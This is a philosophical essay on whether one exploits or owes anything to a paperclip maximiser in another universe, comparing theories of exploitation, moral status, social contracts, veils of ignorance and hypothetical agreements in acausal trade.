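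There is no market between universes, so we have to imagine one. Suppose it contains as many agents like you as maximisers, each with 100 units of matter. You would give up to 10 tonnes of paperclips for each life, since making 10 tonnes means giving up one life at home, and a maximiser would accept anything over 0.4 tonnes. The rate would settle at 2 tonnes per life, which is the full exchange. But if there were ten maximisers for each agent like you, they would compete for your paperclips until the rate fell to 0.4 tonnes, and they would gain nothing from trading. You therefore can't use Wertheimer's test until you have decided who belongs in the imaginary market.

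Robert Goodin thought exploitation meant "playing for advantage" where that is inappropriate. He thought this breaks the norm that we should protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his four conditions for an exploitable dependency: the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, only one particular supplier can provide it, and that supplier is free to withhold it. It is unclear whether a paperclip maximiser *needs* paperclips, because it can survive without them. But they are the only thing it cares about, so if it doesn't need paperclips, it needs other things only as a means to making them.

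Nicholas Vrousalis bases his account of exploitation on domination. You exploit someone if they treat your power over them as a reason to do what you want, and what they do enriches you. The victim therefore has to recognise your power and act because of it. Vrousalis doesn't think the result has to be unfair to count as exploitation, but Richard Arneson argues that it does. A sandwich seller who profits from a customer's hunger wrongs nobody if the price is fair, so Arneson's objection is convincing, at least for ordinary sales.

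Vrousalis's broader definition requires the exploiter to benefit from a "social relationship" with the victim, which you and the maximiser might not have. Jon Elster imagined two groups that never trade. The first works hard only because its members can see the second, a lazy group that they believe is damned. The second avoids work because it wrongly blames the first group's joyless lives on their long hours. It would be strange to say that the hard-working group exploits the lazy one, even if the hard workers gain from the arrangement and the lazy ones lose. You and the maximiser never meet, but if you each act for the other's goals because you expect something in return, you are much closer to trading than Elster's groups are.

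The remaining account is that exploiters use people merely as a means. Jonathan Wolff describes this as using someone's circumstances in a way that fails to acknowledge their standing as an end in themselves. Allen Buchanan's definition also requires the use to be harmful. Neither definition condemns trading with an agent just because you don't care about its goals. Customers who don't care about their baker's ambitions do the baker no wrong by buying bread. On Wolff's Kantian version, you exploit someone when you use their vulnerability to get them to accept something unfair. So this account also depends on a standard of fairness, and it applies only to victims that are ends in themselves, which a paperclip maximiser may not be.

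Benjamin Ferguson thinks unfairness isn't enough to make something exploitation. In his thesis, he argues that theories based on unfairness cover cases we wouldn't ordinarily call exploitation. In a 2020 paper, he added the condition that the exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that the gains wrong the victim. This condition matters between universes because you may never find out why the other agent helped you.

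### Four maximisers

Assume for now that a maximiser can be a victim, and compare these cases:

- The constant helper turns all its matter into people whatever you do. You make no paperclips.
- The mistaken helper also makes people, but only because it wrongly predicts that you will make paperclips in return.
- The ignored maximiser lives in a universe where people can't survive. You could make it 1,000 tonnes of paperclips at a cost of 100 lives, but you don't.
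- The threatened maximiser knows that your universe already contains 500 tonnes of paperclips. It correctly predicts that you will melt them unless it turns all its matter into people, and that if it does, you will leave them alone and make 10 more tonnes.

| Account | Constant helper | Mistaken helper | Ignored maximiser | Threatened maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfair price** | Exploited if its judgement is faulty | Exploited | Not exploited | Exploited |
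| **Vulnerability** | Probably exploited | Exploited | Not exploited, but perhaps neglected | Exploited |
| **Domination** | Not exploited | Not exploited | Not exploited | Exploited |
| **Use merely as a means** | Unclear | Exploited if you encouraged the mistake | Not exploited | Exploited |

The accounts agree that your threat exploits the maximiser. There are 510 tonnes of paperclips if it gives in and only the 200 tonnes it makes itself if it refuses, but there would have been 700 if you had left it alone. You end up with 599 lives instead of 100. Your threat puts the maximiser under undue pressure, and it obeys because of your power. Valdman's account in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) supports the same verdict for a different reason. He argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse.

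The threat counts as a bargain that leaves both sides better off only if you compare 510 tonnes with 200, a starting point you created by making the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. A woman whose hotel room has been burgled on holiday needs cash at once and has only her phone to sell, to the only buyer she can find. The Nash bargaining solution would give her a poor price because it starts from her desperate position, and the result looks unfair because a crime put her there. In your case, you both put the other side in a weak position and gain from the bargain that follows.

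The accounts also agree that you don't exploit the ignored maximiser, because you gain nothing from it. If we count paperclips as a need, it does meet Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency, since it depends on you alone for the extra paperclips and you are free to withhold them. You could exploit it if it had anything you wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018) notes a dispute over whether you dominate someone just by holding a certain kind of power or only by using it. If holding it is enough, you may dominate the ignored maximiser without exploiting it.

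#### The mistaken helper

On Wertheimer's account, you exploit the mistaken helper because it knows less than you do about your plans and would have kept its matter if it had known them. You don't dominate it, because it makes people in order to get paperclips, not because you have power over it. This suggests that exploitation can occur without domination, as when a swindler exploits customers who don't obey him.

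You can't lie to the maximiser, because you can't send it a message, but you can influence what it predicts by making yourself look cooperative, as in Soares's example of a maximiser whose code looks trustworthy to those who don't fully understand it. Doing that on purpose is close to fraud. If the maximiser wrongly predicts that you will cooperate, and you neither encouraged the mistake nor could have known about it, you don't meet Ferguson's condition. If it correctly predicts that you will cheat and keeps its matter, you gain nothing, and it is unclear whether intending to gain is enough for exploitation. Philosophers face the same puzzle about a sweatshop owner who drives his workers hard to make a product that turns out to be worthless.

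Stuart White argued against an unconditional basic income on the principle that if others make sacrifices to contribute to a scheme of cooperation, it is unfair to willingly enjoy the intended benefits unless you are willing to contribute a proportionate share. This principle bears on whether you are excused because you never asked for the help and couldn't have refused it. The mistaken helper gave up 200 tonnes of paperclips for what it took to be a joint scheme. You can still make paperclips, even though you can't return the people it made. You could reply that you never joined the scheme, but that reply is weaker if you deliberately made it look as though you had.

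#### The constant helper

The accounts differ most about the constant helper. If a person gives you something out of kindness, you don't exploit her by accepting it, because she wants you to have it. A paperclip maximiser can't be kind. If it creates people no matter what you do, its reasoning may be faulty. You then benefit from a defect in its judgement, and on Wertheimer's account, you may not use that defect unfairly. Alternatively, it may have adopted a policy of helping everyone because the policy looked likely to get it more paperclips overall. In that case, it took a reasonable risk and happened to meet a partner who gives nothing back.

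Joel Feinberg (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) thought that whenever one person exploits another, the exploiter turns some characteristic of the victim to his own advantage. It is hard to say what you turn to your advantage here, since the constant helper would make the same people if you did nothing. You could be blamed only for making no paperclips, and you make none for the ignored maximiser either. If you wrong the helper but not the ignored maximiser, the difference has to be that you have received something from the helper.

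### Ignoring an agent and taking from it

It can seem odd to object to a stingy bargain but not to ignoring someone. Suppose that if you ignore a paperclip maximiser, you will have 100 lives and it will have 200 tonnes of paperclips. If you instead trade it 210 tonnes for all its matter, you will have 579 lives. The bargain divides the gains very unevenly, but both sides prefer it to no deal.

According to the "non-worseness claim", this bargain can't be morally worse than ignoring the maximiser if you had a right not to deal with it, both of you gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. If it were true, it would seem to be a mistake to blame someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster, since we don't usually blame people who stay at home. Those who accept the claim can conclude that stingy bargains are less bad than they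 look, or that ignoring people is worse than it looks. Someone who takes the second view may object that you neglect the maximiser by ignoring it.

The claim does not excuse someone who keeps everything. The mistaken helper ends up 200 tonnes worse off than if it had ignored you. The threatened maximiser also ends up worse off than if you had left it alone, and it agreed only because of the threat.

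### Being easy to take from

Soares sees no particular virtue in cooperating with something that cooperates no matter what others do, such as a rock marked "cooperate". He thinks an agent that doesn't want others to take advantage of it should stop cooperating unconditionally. The program PrudentBot acts in line with this view, since it defects against unconditional cooperators.

This is sound advice for the constant helper, but it doesn't mean you may take what you like from the helper, just as advice to lock your door doesn't give burglars permission to come in when you forget. Unlike a rock, an agent may have goals, so taking from it may harm it.

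Being responsible for your own vulnerability doesn't obviously excuse those who profit from it. Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a traveller stranded in the desert through his own poor planning. Someone who demands all the traveller's possessions in return for rescuing him still exploits him, because the terms are unfair.

One objection to a duty not to exploit others, as Ferguson points out, is that it can leave you open to exploitation yourself. If others must go easy on you whenever you are vulnerable, you can take risks at their expense, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a paperclip maximiser that knew you would always repay its help could create people you barely value and leave you to make paperclips in return.

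Serena Olsaretti's work allows for a position in between. She distinguishes what people are responsible for from which consequences of their choices it is fair for them to bear. The constant helper may have brought its losses on itself, but that doesn't show that losing everything is fair. You might owe it less than the 1,000 tonnes of a full exchange but still have to replace the 200 tonnes it gave up. Replacing them would reduce your total from 600 lives to 580.

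### Whether a paperclip maximiser can be a victim

All this assumes that a maximiser can be a victim. If moral standing requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, then you can't exploit Yudkowsky's maximiser, which feels neither pleasure nor pain. You could deceive or threaten it without wronging it. If it were alone in its universe, there would be nobody there you could wrong unless it created people.

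Another maximiser might be sentient. An agent could consistently maximise paperclips and enjoy each one it makes. On global workspace theory, which links consciousness to the way a mind makes information available to its different parts, a very sophisticated agent could well be conscious. A maximiser that felt nothing itself might also build workers that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. So before concluding that nothing in its universe matters morally, you would have to consider whether its parts and tools are sentient, as well as the maximiser itself.

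Sentience alone may not give the mistaken helper much of a complaint about being cheated. Suppose only its conscious experiences matter to its welfare. It never sees your universe, so it never learns that you made no paperclips, and it can enjoy its false belief in them as much as it would have enjoyed a true one. Your cheating then wouldn't reduce its pleasure, though it would still have lost any pleasure it could have had from making its own 200 tonnes. We need a broader view of welfare to explain why the missing paperclips matter to it.

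#### Desires without feelings

On another view, an agent can matter morally because it wants things, even if it isn't conscious. The post *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* discusses an interview in which Shulman says we should pay attention to AIs that have preferences about how the world is, and puts less emphasis on whether they are conscious. A comment on the post argues that people's welfare includes concerns beyond their own experiences, such as the welfare of their children or being remembered after they die. It suggests that counting only experiences looks more arbitrary if consciousness has no special non-physical ingredient.

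A maximiser's interest in paperclips it will never see resembles a person's interest in being remembered. On this view, the mistaken helper loses something when you make no paperclips, even if it never finds out. In a universe containing only a maximiser, the maximiser's good would count, and melting its paperclips would be bad for it even if it felt nothing.

It is much less clear how much a paperclip maximiser's good should count. People's desires usually have limits, but a maximiser always wants more paperclips. If each additional tonne of paperclips mattered as much as the one before, a single maximiser's desires could outweigh the needs of everyone in your universe. You could instead give each agent the same total weight, however much it wants, but then a maximiser could gain weight by copying itself. You would also have to explain why a maximiser has desires while a thermostat, which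 likewise pushes the world toward a particular state, presumably doesn't.

#### Rational agency

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves. A paperclip maximiser makes plans, predicts other agents and keeps agreements when that serves its goal. If being able to pursue goals rationally is enough to make it an end in itself, it has moral standing whether or not it feels anything. But Kant based the dignity of rational beings on their capacity to act on moral principles, and a maximiser keeps promises only to get more paperclips. If it can't reject a goal or keep a promise for moral reasons, it doesn't seem to qualify as an end in itself.

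If the weaker standard is enough, the maximiser is the one person in its universe and you owe it respect, so you shouldn't threaten it or trick it into helping you. That doesn't mean you should make it as many paperclips as you can, because respecting a rational agent is different from adopting its goals. A maximiser you threatened would have a complaint, and so would one that helped you because of a mistake you had encouraged. One you ignored would have a much weaker complaint. On the desire view, by contrast, every paperclip you withhold leaves a desire unsatisfied, whether you trick the maximiser or ignore it.

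Anyone unsure which view is right should be wary of settling on the one that lets them keep the most matter. Ferguson's condition covers what exploiters ought to have believed as well as what they did believe. Some slaveholders may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races, but they could see the evidence against it, so he would still count them as exploiters. The comparison is limited, because slaveholders could also see that their slaves suffered, whereas Yudkowsky stipulates that his maximiser doesn't.

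### Welfare and worthwhile goals

Even if a maximiser's welfare counts, its goal may not be worth promoting. The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between being a moral patient, for example by being able to suffer in a way that matters, and having preferences that we think it is morally good to satisfy. A maximiser that suffered would be a moral patient, and it would be wrong to torment it, but that wouldn't make a universe full of paperclips a good outcome. An agent that wanted people to flourish but felt nothing would have a goal worth promoting, even if you couldn't wrong the agent itself.

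Christiano worries that compassionate people who argue that we should care about the welfare of AIs may end up implying that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. He thinks an AI's preferences matter more for the long-term future than whether it is a moral patient, because its preferences determine what it does with the universe. He compares an AI with alien goals to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising something like profit. That might turn out to be valuable, but it isn't obvious.

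Readers have disagreed about how separate the two questions are. In the comments on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one person points out that nothing guarantees conscious beings will do good things. Another replies that a future with vast numbers of conscious AIs pursuing their own goals could plausibly be wonderful. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) distinguish the danger of creating AIs whose goals make them a threat to humanity from the danger of mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration.

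The reply about conscious AIs is more plausible if they enjoy reaching their goals. A person's desire for a luxury watch doesn't seem much nobler than a desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch is still good for her. Likewise, a universe of paperclips might be good for a maximiser that enjoyed them. The value would then come from its enjoyment, and you would have no reason to prefer its paperclips to anything else it would enjoy as much.

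You can also owe the maximiser something even if its goal isn't worthwhile. If you promise someone a watch for her work, you owe her the watch even if you think expensive watches are silly. If the mistaken helper can be a victim, you may owe it paperclips for the same reason. The ignored maximiser has done nothing for you, so you don't owe it paperclips as payment.

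## Deciding whether there is a moral duty to cooperate

You might still owe the maximiser paperclips for some other reason. Most people think they ought to pull a drowning stranger out of a pond, even though the stranger has done nothing for them. If you have a similar duty to the maximiser, it could require you to make paperclips even when the maximiser's choice is too loosely linked to yours for making them to serve your own goals. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for such a duty and disagree about whom it protects.

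### Morality as a rational bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He thought you should be willing to give up some personal gain to follow a joint plan close to the one you and others would have agreed on if you had bargained rationally. He called people who do this constrained maximisers. He argued that being one is in your interest, because others can partly see what you are like and won't cooperate with you if you would cheat. He also argued that if it is rational to become such a person, it is rational to act like one even when cheating would gain you more.

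Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can offer, but they can't start from what they could seize by force. Under a rule he called the Lockean proviso, each must avoid leaving the others worse off than if they had never dealt with one another, except to avoid becoming worse off itself. This rule gives plausible results for the maximisers in the previous section. The mistaken helper has 200 tonnes less than it would have had if you didn't exist, so it has at least some basis for a complaint. The ignored maximiser has no complaint, because it has exactly what it would have had without you.

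The main objection is that the theory leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. A maximiser that feels nothing gets a place in the bargain if it can make 500 people for you, while a million animals in constant pain get none, and you could hurt them for fun unless some more powerful bargainer happened to mind. Being useful doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose a weak neighbour would bring you two fish a day in return for your help, but you could catch three a day by taking his boat and leaving him to starve. The proviso wouldn't stop you, because it only restrains people who intend to cooperate with each other, and you do better by not cooperating with him. Gauthier can't reply, as philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon can, that his social contract covers only part of morality, because he wanted to convince even agents who care about nothing but their own goals.

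Gauthier also has to explain why a bargain that never took place should bind anyone. If a billionaire had offered you a fortune to become the sort of person who gives her car to the next man called Brian, you would have agreed. No one made that offer, so you can keep your car when you meet a Brian. Gauthier answered that everyone can't actually sit down and bargain, and that following the terms they would have reached brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That ideal is attractive, but a paperclip maximiser has no reason to care about it.

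For someone deciding whether to make paperclips, Gauthier's theory has mostly the same implications as the updateless view. Under his theory, you should keep a bargain that looked good in advance, but you have no duty to help the maximiser if it has nothing you want or can't tell whether you would cheat.

### What a veil of ignorance should hide

To protect the powerless, John Rawls imagined an original position in which bargainers choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil roughly hides the facts about them that are morally irrelevant to the choice. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor has no reason to favour the rich. Harsanyi had earlier proposed a similar test, in which you imagine having an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives people the highest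 average welfare.

In the case of the ignored maximiser, the answer depends heavily on what the veil hides. Your 100 units of matter can support 100 people or make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips. The maximiser's 100 units can make 200 tonnes of paperclips but can't support anyone. Suppose the veil hides only which universe each of you will get. If you each keep what you get, you expect ½ × 100 = 50 lives, and the maximiser expects ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 200 = 600 tonnes.

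You could both do better by agreeing in advance how each universe will be used, whoever gets it. For example, whoever gets the better universe could use 55% of its matter for people and 45% for paperclips, and whoever gets the barren one could make only paperclips. You would then be sure of 55 lives, and the maximiser would be sure of 450 + 200 = 650 tonnes. Any share for people between 50% and 60% benefits you both. So even a veil that doesn't hide your values implies that you should turn 40% to 50% of your matter into paperclips, for an agent that can do nothing for you.

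Rawls's veil also hides people's tastes and ambitions. They can still choose, because he assumes that everyone wants certain goods, such as liberty and income, whatever else they want. Matter could be such a good here, since you and the maximiser both want it. But you each already have 100 units, so if a fair share means an equal amount of matter, you owe the maximiser nothing.

In Harsanyi's test, you imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances, so you need a scale for comparing lives with paperclips. You could count each side's best possible outcome as 1, which is 100 lives for you and 1,200 tonnes of paperclips for the maximiser. A unit of your matter then adds 0.01 to your score if you use it for people and about 0.008 to the maximiser's if you use it for paperclips, so you should use all your matter for people. But if you count the 200 tonnes that the maximiser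 can make alone as 1, the same unit adds 0.05 to its score, and you should make only paperclips.

| What the veil hides | How you choose | Share of your matter for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Which universe each of you gets** | A deal that benefits both | 50% to 60% |
| **Your values as well** | Highest average, 1,200 tonnes count as 1 | 100% |
| **Your values as well** | Highest average, 200 tonnes count as 1 | 0% |
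| **Your values as well** | Best result for whoever scores lower, 1,200 tonnes count as 1 | About 55% |

The case for hiding your values behind a veil of ignorance is that you didn't choose them, just as you didn't choose where you were born. But it is hard to believe that it is morally irrelevant that people matter more than paperclips. Someone who has forgotten this seems badly placed to make a moral judgement about either. Rawls's bargainers may forget their religion or careers, but they are still choosing on behalf of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the original position as a general agreement among members of an ongoing society, and you and the paperclip maximiser do not share a society.

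Arvan (2016), in *Rightness as Fairness*, proposes an "Absolute Veil of Ignorance", which is thicker than Rawls's. Behind it, your interests could turn out to be those of any sentient being, human or not, and you aren't allowed to favour the likelier ones. He concludes that we should aim to help all sentient beings achieve goals that they want help with and can't best achieve alone. He says we should decide how to share the burdens through a negotiation in which everyone affected has equal power, or imagine one if we can't hold it. On this view, a sentient paperclip maximiser would have some claim on your help, but Yudkowsky's maximiser, which feels nothing, would not.

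Arvan's rule against betting causes trouble here. If you might be any possible sentient being, you might be a paperclip maximiser or a paperclip minimiser, and anything you do for one harms the other. Arvan thinks people should adjust their goals to make them compatible where they can, as when two people want the same house and one of them looks for another, but a maximiser and a minimiser have no second choice.

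### The golden rule

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and not only because kindness is often repaid. He wants to relieve the suffering of very poor people and farmed animals, who have little to offer him, largely because he would want them to do the same if their situations were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would object to one country cheating another.

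The rule is hard to apply to a paperclip maximiser. If you imagine yourself in its universe with your own values, you would want someone to make people, which is no use to the maximiser. If you imagine having its values as well, you would want paperclips, but by that reasoning you should also help a sadist to hurt people. Christiano says he would find the argument extremely compelling if the other side came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do, but admits that there are almost certainly differences. He also accepts that handing the universe over to a paperclip maximiser would be a problem.

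#### An exchange between civilisations

Christiano extends the golden rule with a plan he calls implausible and "completely insane". A civilisation about to build a powerful AI may face a 10% risk of extinction. Instead of taking that risk, it could simulate the evolution of life until another civilisation appears, show that civilisation the real world, and give it control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's, and none would have to take the risk.

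The problem is that some civilisations will accept a new world without giving up their own. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, of which 50 are willing to swap. If those 50 keep their worlds and take the risk, 45 of them survive on average. If they hand their worlds over at random, only about 25 worlds go to civilisations that swap. So they should first test whether the simulated civilisation would do the same. If the test works perfectly, all 50 worlds go to civilisations that swap.

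The test also has to check whether the recipient would test others. Giving control to an unconditional cooperator, which would give its world to anyone, is no better than choosing a recipient at random. If only one civilisation in ten passes, you have to simulate ten on average to find one, so the plan takes ten times as much computation. Christiano thinks that even a causal theorist has reason to be generous, because she might be in a simulation where someone is testing her.

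The weak fare better under this plan than under Gauthier's bargain. The test depends on what an agent would do if it had power, so an agent that can't repay you can still pass. The ignored maximiser might be willing to help people if they could live in its universe. But an agent that passes can still have a worthless goal. A maximiser that passed would presumably fill most of the world you gave it with paperclips. The exchange appeals to Christiano because he expects a civilisation that evolved much as ours did to do something good with the world it receives.

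#### Counting one intuition twice

Wei Dai asked Christiano whether the golden rule tells us what to value or how to decide. If you value aliens' welfare and also reason updatelessly, you may be counting the same intuition twice, which could make you too generous, or too sure that you should be generous.

Suppose your only evidence is a strong feeling that you ought to spend a fifth of your matter on the maximiser. You could explain the feeling by saying that you care about the maximiser for its own sake. Or you could say that you care only about people, and that spending a fifth is part of the best policy for agents who might have been in each other's position. Either explanation accounts for the whole feeling, so if you adopt both and add the results, you might spend two fifths, twice what your evidence supports.

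Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition we have before we separate values from decision theory, a separation he finds very murky. If we learn that decision theory captures the intuition, the intuition becomes weaker evidence about what we value, and vice versa. He said one would partly "screen off" the other, though he might endorse some forms of double counting.

A duty to cooperate could rest on concern for the other agent's welfare or on concern for keeping deals, and two cases seem to help tell these reasons apart. An injured deer can't bargain with you or do anything for you, so if you still think you should help it, you probably care about its welfare. If you would keep a deal with someone whose goals you despise, you probably care about keeping deals. If you have both reactions, you have evidence for both reasons and can count each once. A maximiser that feels nothing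 and has nothing to offer doesn't produce either reaction very strongly.

### Respecting agents with alien values

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we should give other agents' preferences some weight simply because they have them. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) He doesn't think we should satisfy every preference equally, since that would include sadists' preferences. He also thinks we should try to be agents that aliens wouldn't fear the way Yudkowsky fears paperclip maximisers. That includes not killing or enslaving them, treating them with dignity, and helping them on their own terms when we can do so with little sacrifice.

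Carlsmith's main example is a group of people who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours well and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Likewise, if you woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers where nobody suffered, he thinks you should mostly leave them alone, even if you could take over and put their factories to better use.

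He is unusually open to extending this respect to agents that aren't sentient. He doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough for so much of morality to depend on it, and points out that aliens might say we don't matter because our minds lack some feature that theirs have. But he admits that he would then need another way to explain why we don't owe thermostats the same respect. He suggests that the answer might depend on how sophisticated an agent is and whether it could have been a good partner in other circumstances.

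Tolerance doesn't require you to make anyone's paperclips for them. A neighbour who leaves the collectors alone has done her duty by them, even if she never buys them a box. You can't interfere with the maximiser in another universe, so a duty to leave it alone requires no sacrifice from you. Carlsmith goes further and calls for helping others when you can do so at little sacrifice. In the example, making 10 tonnes of paperclips means giving up one life, which is a large sacrifice. But your universe may also contain matter that can't be used to support people, and you could turn some of that into paperclips while giving up little.

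Carlsmith also sets a limit by imagining that the paperclip lovers become so successful, by entirely fair means, that they control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps their rights and a comfortable place to live, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He thinks that would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder or theft.

#### Norms across civilisations

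The mathematician Andrew Critch reaches a similar conclusion by considering many civilisations at once. He thinks people worry too much about trades with one particular distant agent, and that it would be better to ask which norms a great many civilisations could agree on, each reasoning alone. Each civilisation would have to consider what the others conclude, including what they conclude about its own reasoning, and this seems to go on forever. Critch addresses this problem with Payor's lemma.

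Let X be "everyone keeps the norm". As before, □X means that there is a proof of X. Suppose everyone will keep the norm if there is a proof of "□X → X", which means that a proof of X would be enough to make X true. In symbols, □(□X → X) → X. The proof then takes only a few steps:

1. If X is true, "□X → X" is true as well, so anyone with a proof of X can easily prove "□X → X". In symbols, □X → □(□X → X).
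2. Together with our assumption, this gives □X → X.
3. We have just proved "□X → X", so □(□X → X).
4. By our assumption again, X is true, and everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma shows that this kind of reasoning can come to an end, but not which norms civilisations will support. The same four steps would work for a norm of making paperclips, so Critch needs a separate argument about the content of the norms. He suggests that respect for boundaries is likely to be one of them, because living things and societies all depend on boundaries, from cell membranes and skin to fences and national borders. Asking for consent before entering someone's home is a norm of this kind, unlike copying this season's fashions. He expects widely shared norms to look much like ordinary decency, though he doesn't think they are so compelling that every agent will obey them.

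Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging all their goals into one. He also pointed out that many of the agents might be AIs that their makers created by accident with the wrong goals. Critch replied that merging raises questions about boundaries too. The civilisations would have to decide whether to add their values together or multiply them, and how to deal with an agent that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. That is a fair answer to Dai's question, but it doesn't show that AIs created by accident would care about consent.

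In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom goes further than Critch and argues that we may have a moral reason to follow the norms of more advanced civilisations, if there are any. He compares us to a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to shut it. He also thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever way of sharing influence seems fairest to us, such as one vote per person or one per civilisation. A 2026 LessWrong post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and how similarly they think.

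A norm can also be popular and wrong. If most civilisations were paperclip maximisers, they might all agree that living things waste metal that could be made into paperclips, but their agreement wouldn't give you a duty to agree. With only two universes, there is no majority to defer to. You and the maximiser would both have to accept any shared norm, so you would be back to bargaining with it. Critch advises making what many civilisations would value, and he considers paperclips a silly thing to value.

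### Goals you might have had, and people at home

In his model of acausal trade, Armstrong assumes that you have no responsibility to goals you might have had. If you value people but could have turned out to value paperclips, you have no duty to make paperclips. He also assumes you have no responsibility to agents that exist but give you nothing in return. He presents this as a simplification and warns that dropping it could change the subject radically. Acausal trade might then reduce to promoting a weighted mixture of all the goals that agents could have had.

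His point that you gain nothing by serving such goals doesn't show that you have no duty to them, because a duty can require you to give something up. But people who believe in duties to possible goals have to say how they would weigh those goals against each other. If they simply add up all the goals, they will have to use most of their matter for the ones that are easiest to satisfy, such as a creature's desire for a very large number of very small dots.

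The people in your own universe have a more ordinary claim on its matter. Suppose your 100 units of matter are keeping 100 people alive. If you turn those units into paperclips and the maximiser makes 500 people in return, more people will exist in total, but the original 100 will die and gain nothing. They could reasonably object that you had no right to trade them away. If nobody is using the matter yet, no existing person has that complaint, although you still give up the lives it could have supported.

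It also matters whose resources are being used. You may give your own money to an unusual cause, but a trustee who did the same with her clients' money would be abusing her position. Anyone who controls most of a universe is much more like the trustee. She might defend a fair exchange with a real maximiser as a good investment for people in general. Giving paperclips to an agent that can't give anything back would be much harder to defend, especially if the agent can't suffer and never existed.

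### Agreements that nobody made

Gauthier's bargain and Rawls's original position both rely on hypothetical agreements, as does the friendly AI's supposed obligation to a maximiser that Alice never started. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual agreement can be a reason to do something even if it turns out to be a bad deal for you, but the fact that you would have agreed does not add a reason of that kind.

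In one of his examples, you own a painting. On Monday you don't know what it is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday you find out that it is valuable. You were lucky that nobody offered you $100 on Monday, but it wouldn't be fair for a court to make you sell at that price on Wednesday just because you would have accepted it then.

Dworkin distinguishes your antecedent interest, which depends on what you know when you choose, from your actual interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in your antecedent interest even if the horse loses. The 60/40 deal was in humanity's antecedent interest before Alice's toss, but it is against humanity's actual interest once the coin lands heads. Dworkin thinks the fact that a choice would have suited people when they knew less is a bad argument for holding them to it.

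He allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him blood if there is every reason to think he would agree. But this patient would agree now, in his present condition. The friendly AI would have agreed only before it learned how the coin had landed. (A trade between two real universes is closer to the patient's case if both sides would still accept it today.)

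Dworkin also explains why hypothetical agreements can seem to carry weight. Suppose you are about to win a hand of poker when you discover that a card is missing. Your opponent wants to abandon the hand, and says that before the game you would have agreed to a rule requiring this. Her real point is that the rule is fair, and that only someone who was about to win would deny it. Similarly, if you tell the friendly AI that it would have agreed to share, you still have to show that sharing is fair. You could argue that neither AI did anything to deserve winning the toss. That is a good reason to share with a loser who exists, but it is less clear how a universe can be unfairly divided when the only agent in it gets everything.

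An updateless agent can accept all this, since it shares because sharing was part of the best policy. That reason comes from its decision theory and doesn't make sharing a moral duty. Dworkin was also writing about what courts and governments may force people to do, so someone could agree with him and still think a decent person would share voluntarily.

### Duties to an impossible agent

A debt can depend on a mathematical fact. If you bet your neighbour $10 that the millionth digit of pi is even, and it turns out to be odd, you owe her $10. The digit could never have been even, but you still owe her the money because she exists and you both accepted the bet.

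In Wei Dai's bargaining problem, the staple maximiser that asks for your universe also exists, but you never made a bargain with it. If Alice uses a digit of pi to choose between her AIs, there is no bargain, and the paperclip maximiser doesn't exist to make one, because it could have existed only if a false mathematical statement were true.

It is hard to see how you could owe such an agent anything. People keep promises to the dead, who used to exist, and try to leave a habitable planet for future generations, who will exist. But few people think a couple wrongs the children it decides not to have, even though those children could have existed. Alice's maximiser, which could not have existed, has an even weaker claim. If a false statement about pi is enough to give it a claim, the same statement can give an equal claim to a minimiser that wants the opposite.

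One could therefore conclude that you have no duty to cooperate in these cases. If Dworkin's objection is right, there is no agreement to break, and keeping everything has no victim. Armstrong adds that even if an ideal functional theorist ought to honour such deals, human beings aren't ideal functional theorists, so neither we nor the agents we create have to. But on this view, someone who would happily have benefited from the maximiser's half of the bargain could still refuse to do her own half and say that nobody is worse off. She seems to have done something shabby, even if we can't name anyone she has wronged.

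A different answer is that you owe something to real agents in mirrored cases, such as staple maximisers that won similar games in other universes and gave up real staples by handing over control. If you want paperclips and benefit from their sacrifices, you may owe it to them to do your part under White's principle about schemes of cooperation.

This duty could apply even when keeping everything would best serve your own goals. Suppose the staple maximisers hand over control whatever you do. You gain nothing by joining in, but if you don't, you benefit from others' sacrifices without contributing. The duty requires only a proportionate share, and it depends on what real agents have done. If they don't exist, or if they all keep their universes for themselves, you owe them nothing. You will probably never find out, though, and a guess that such agents exist is a weak reason to take matter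 away from people who certainly do.

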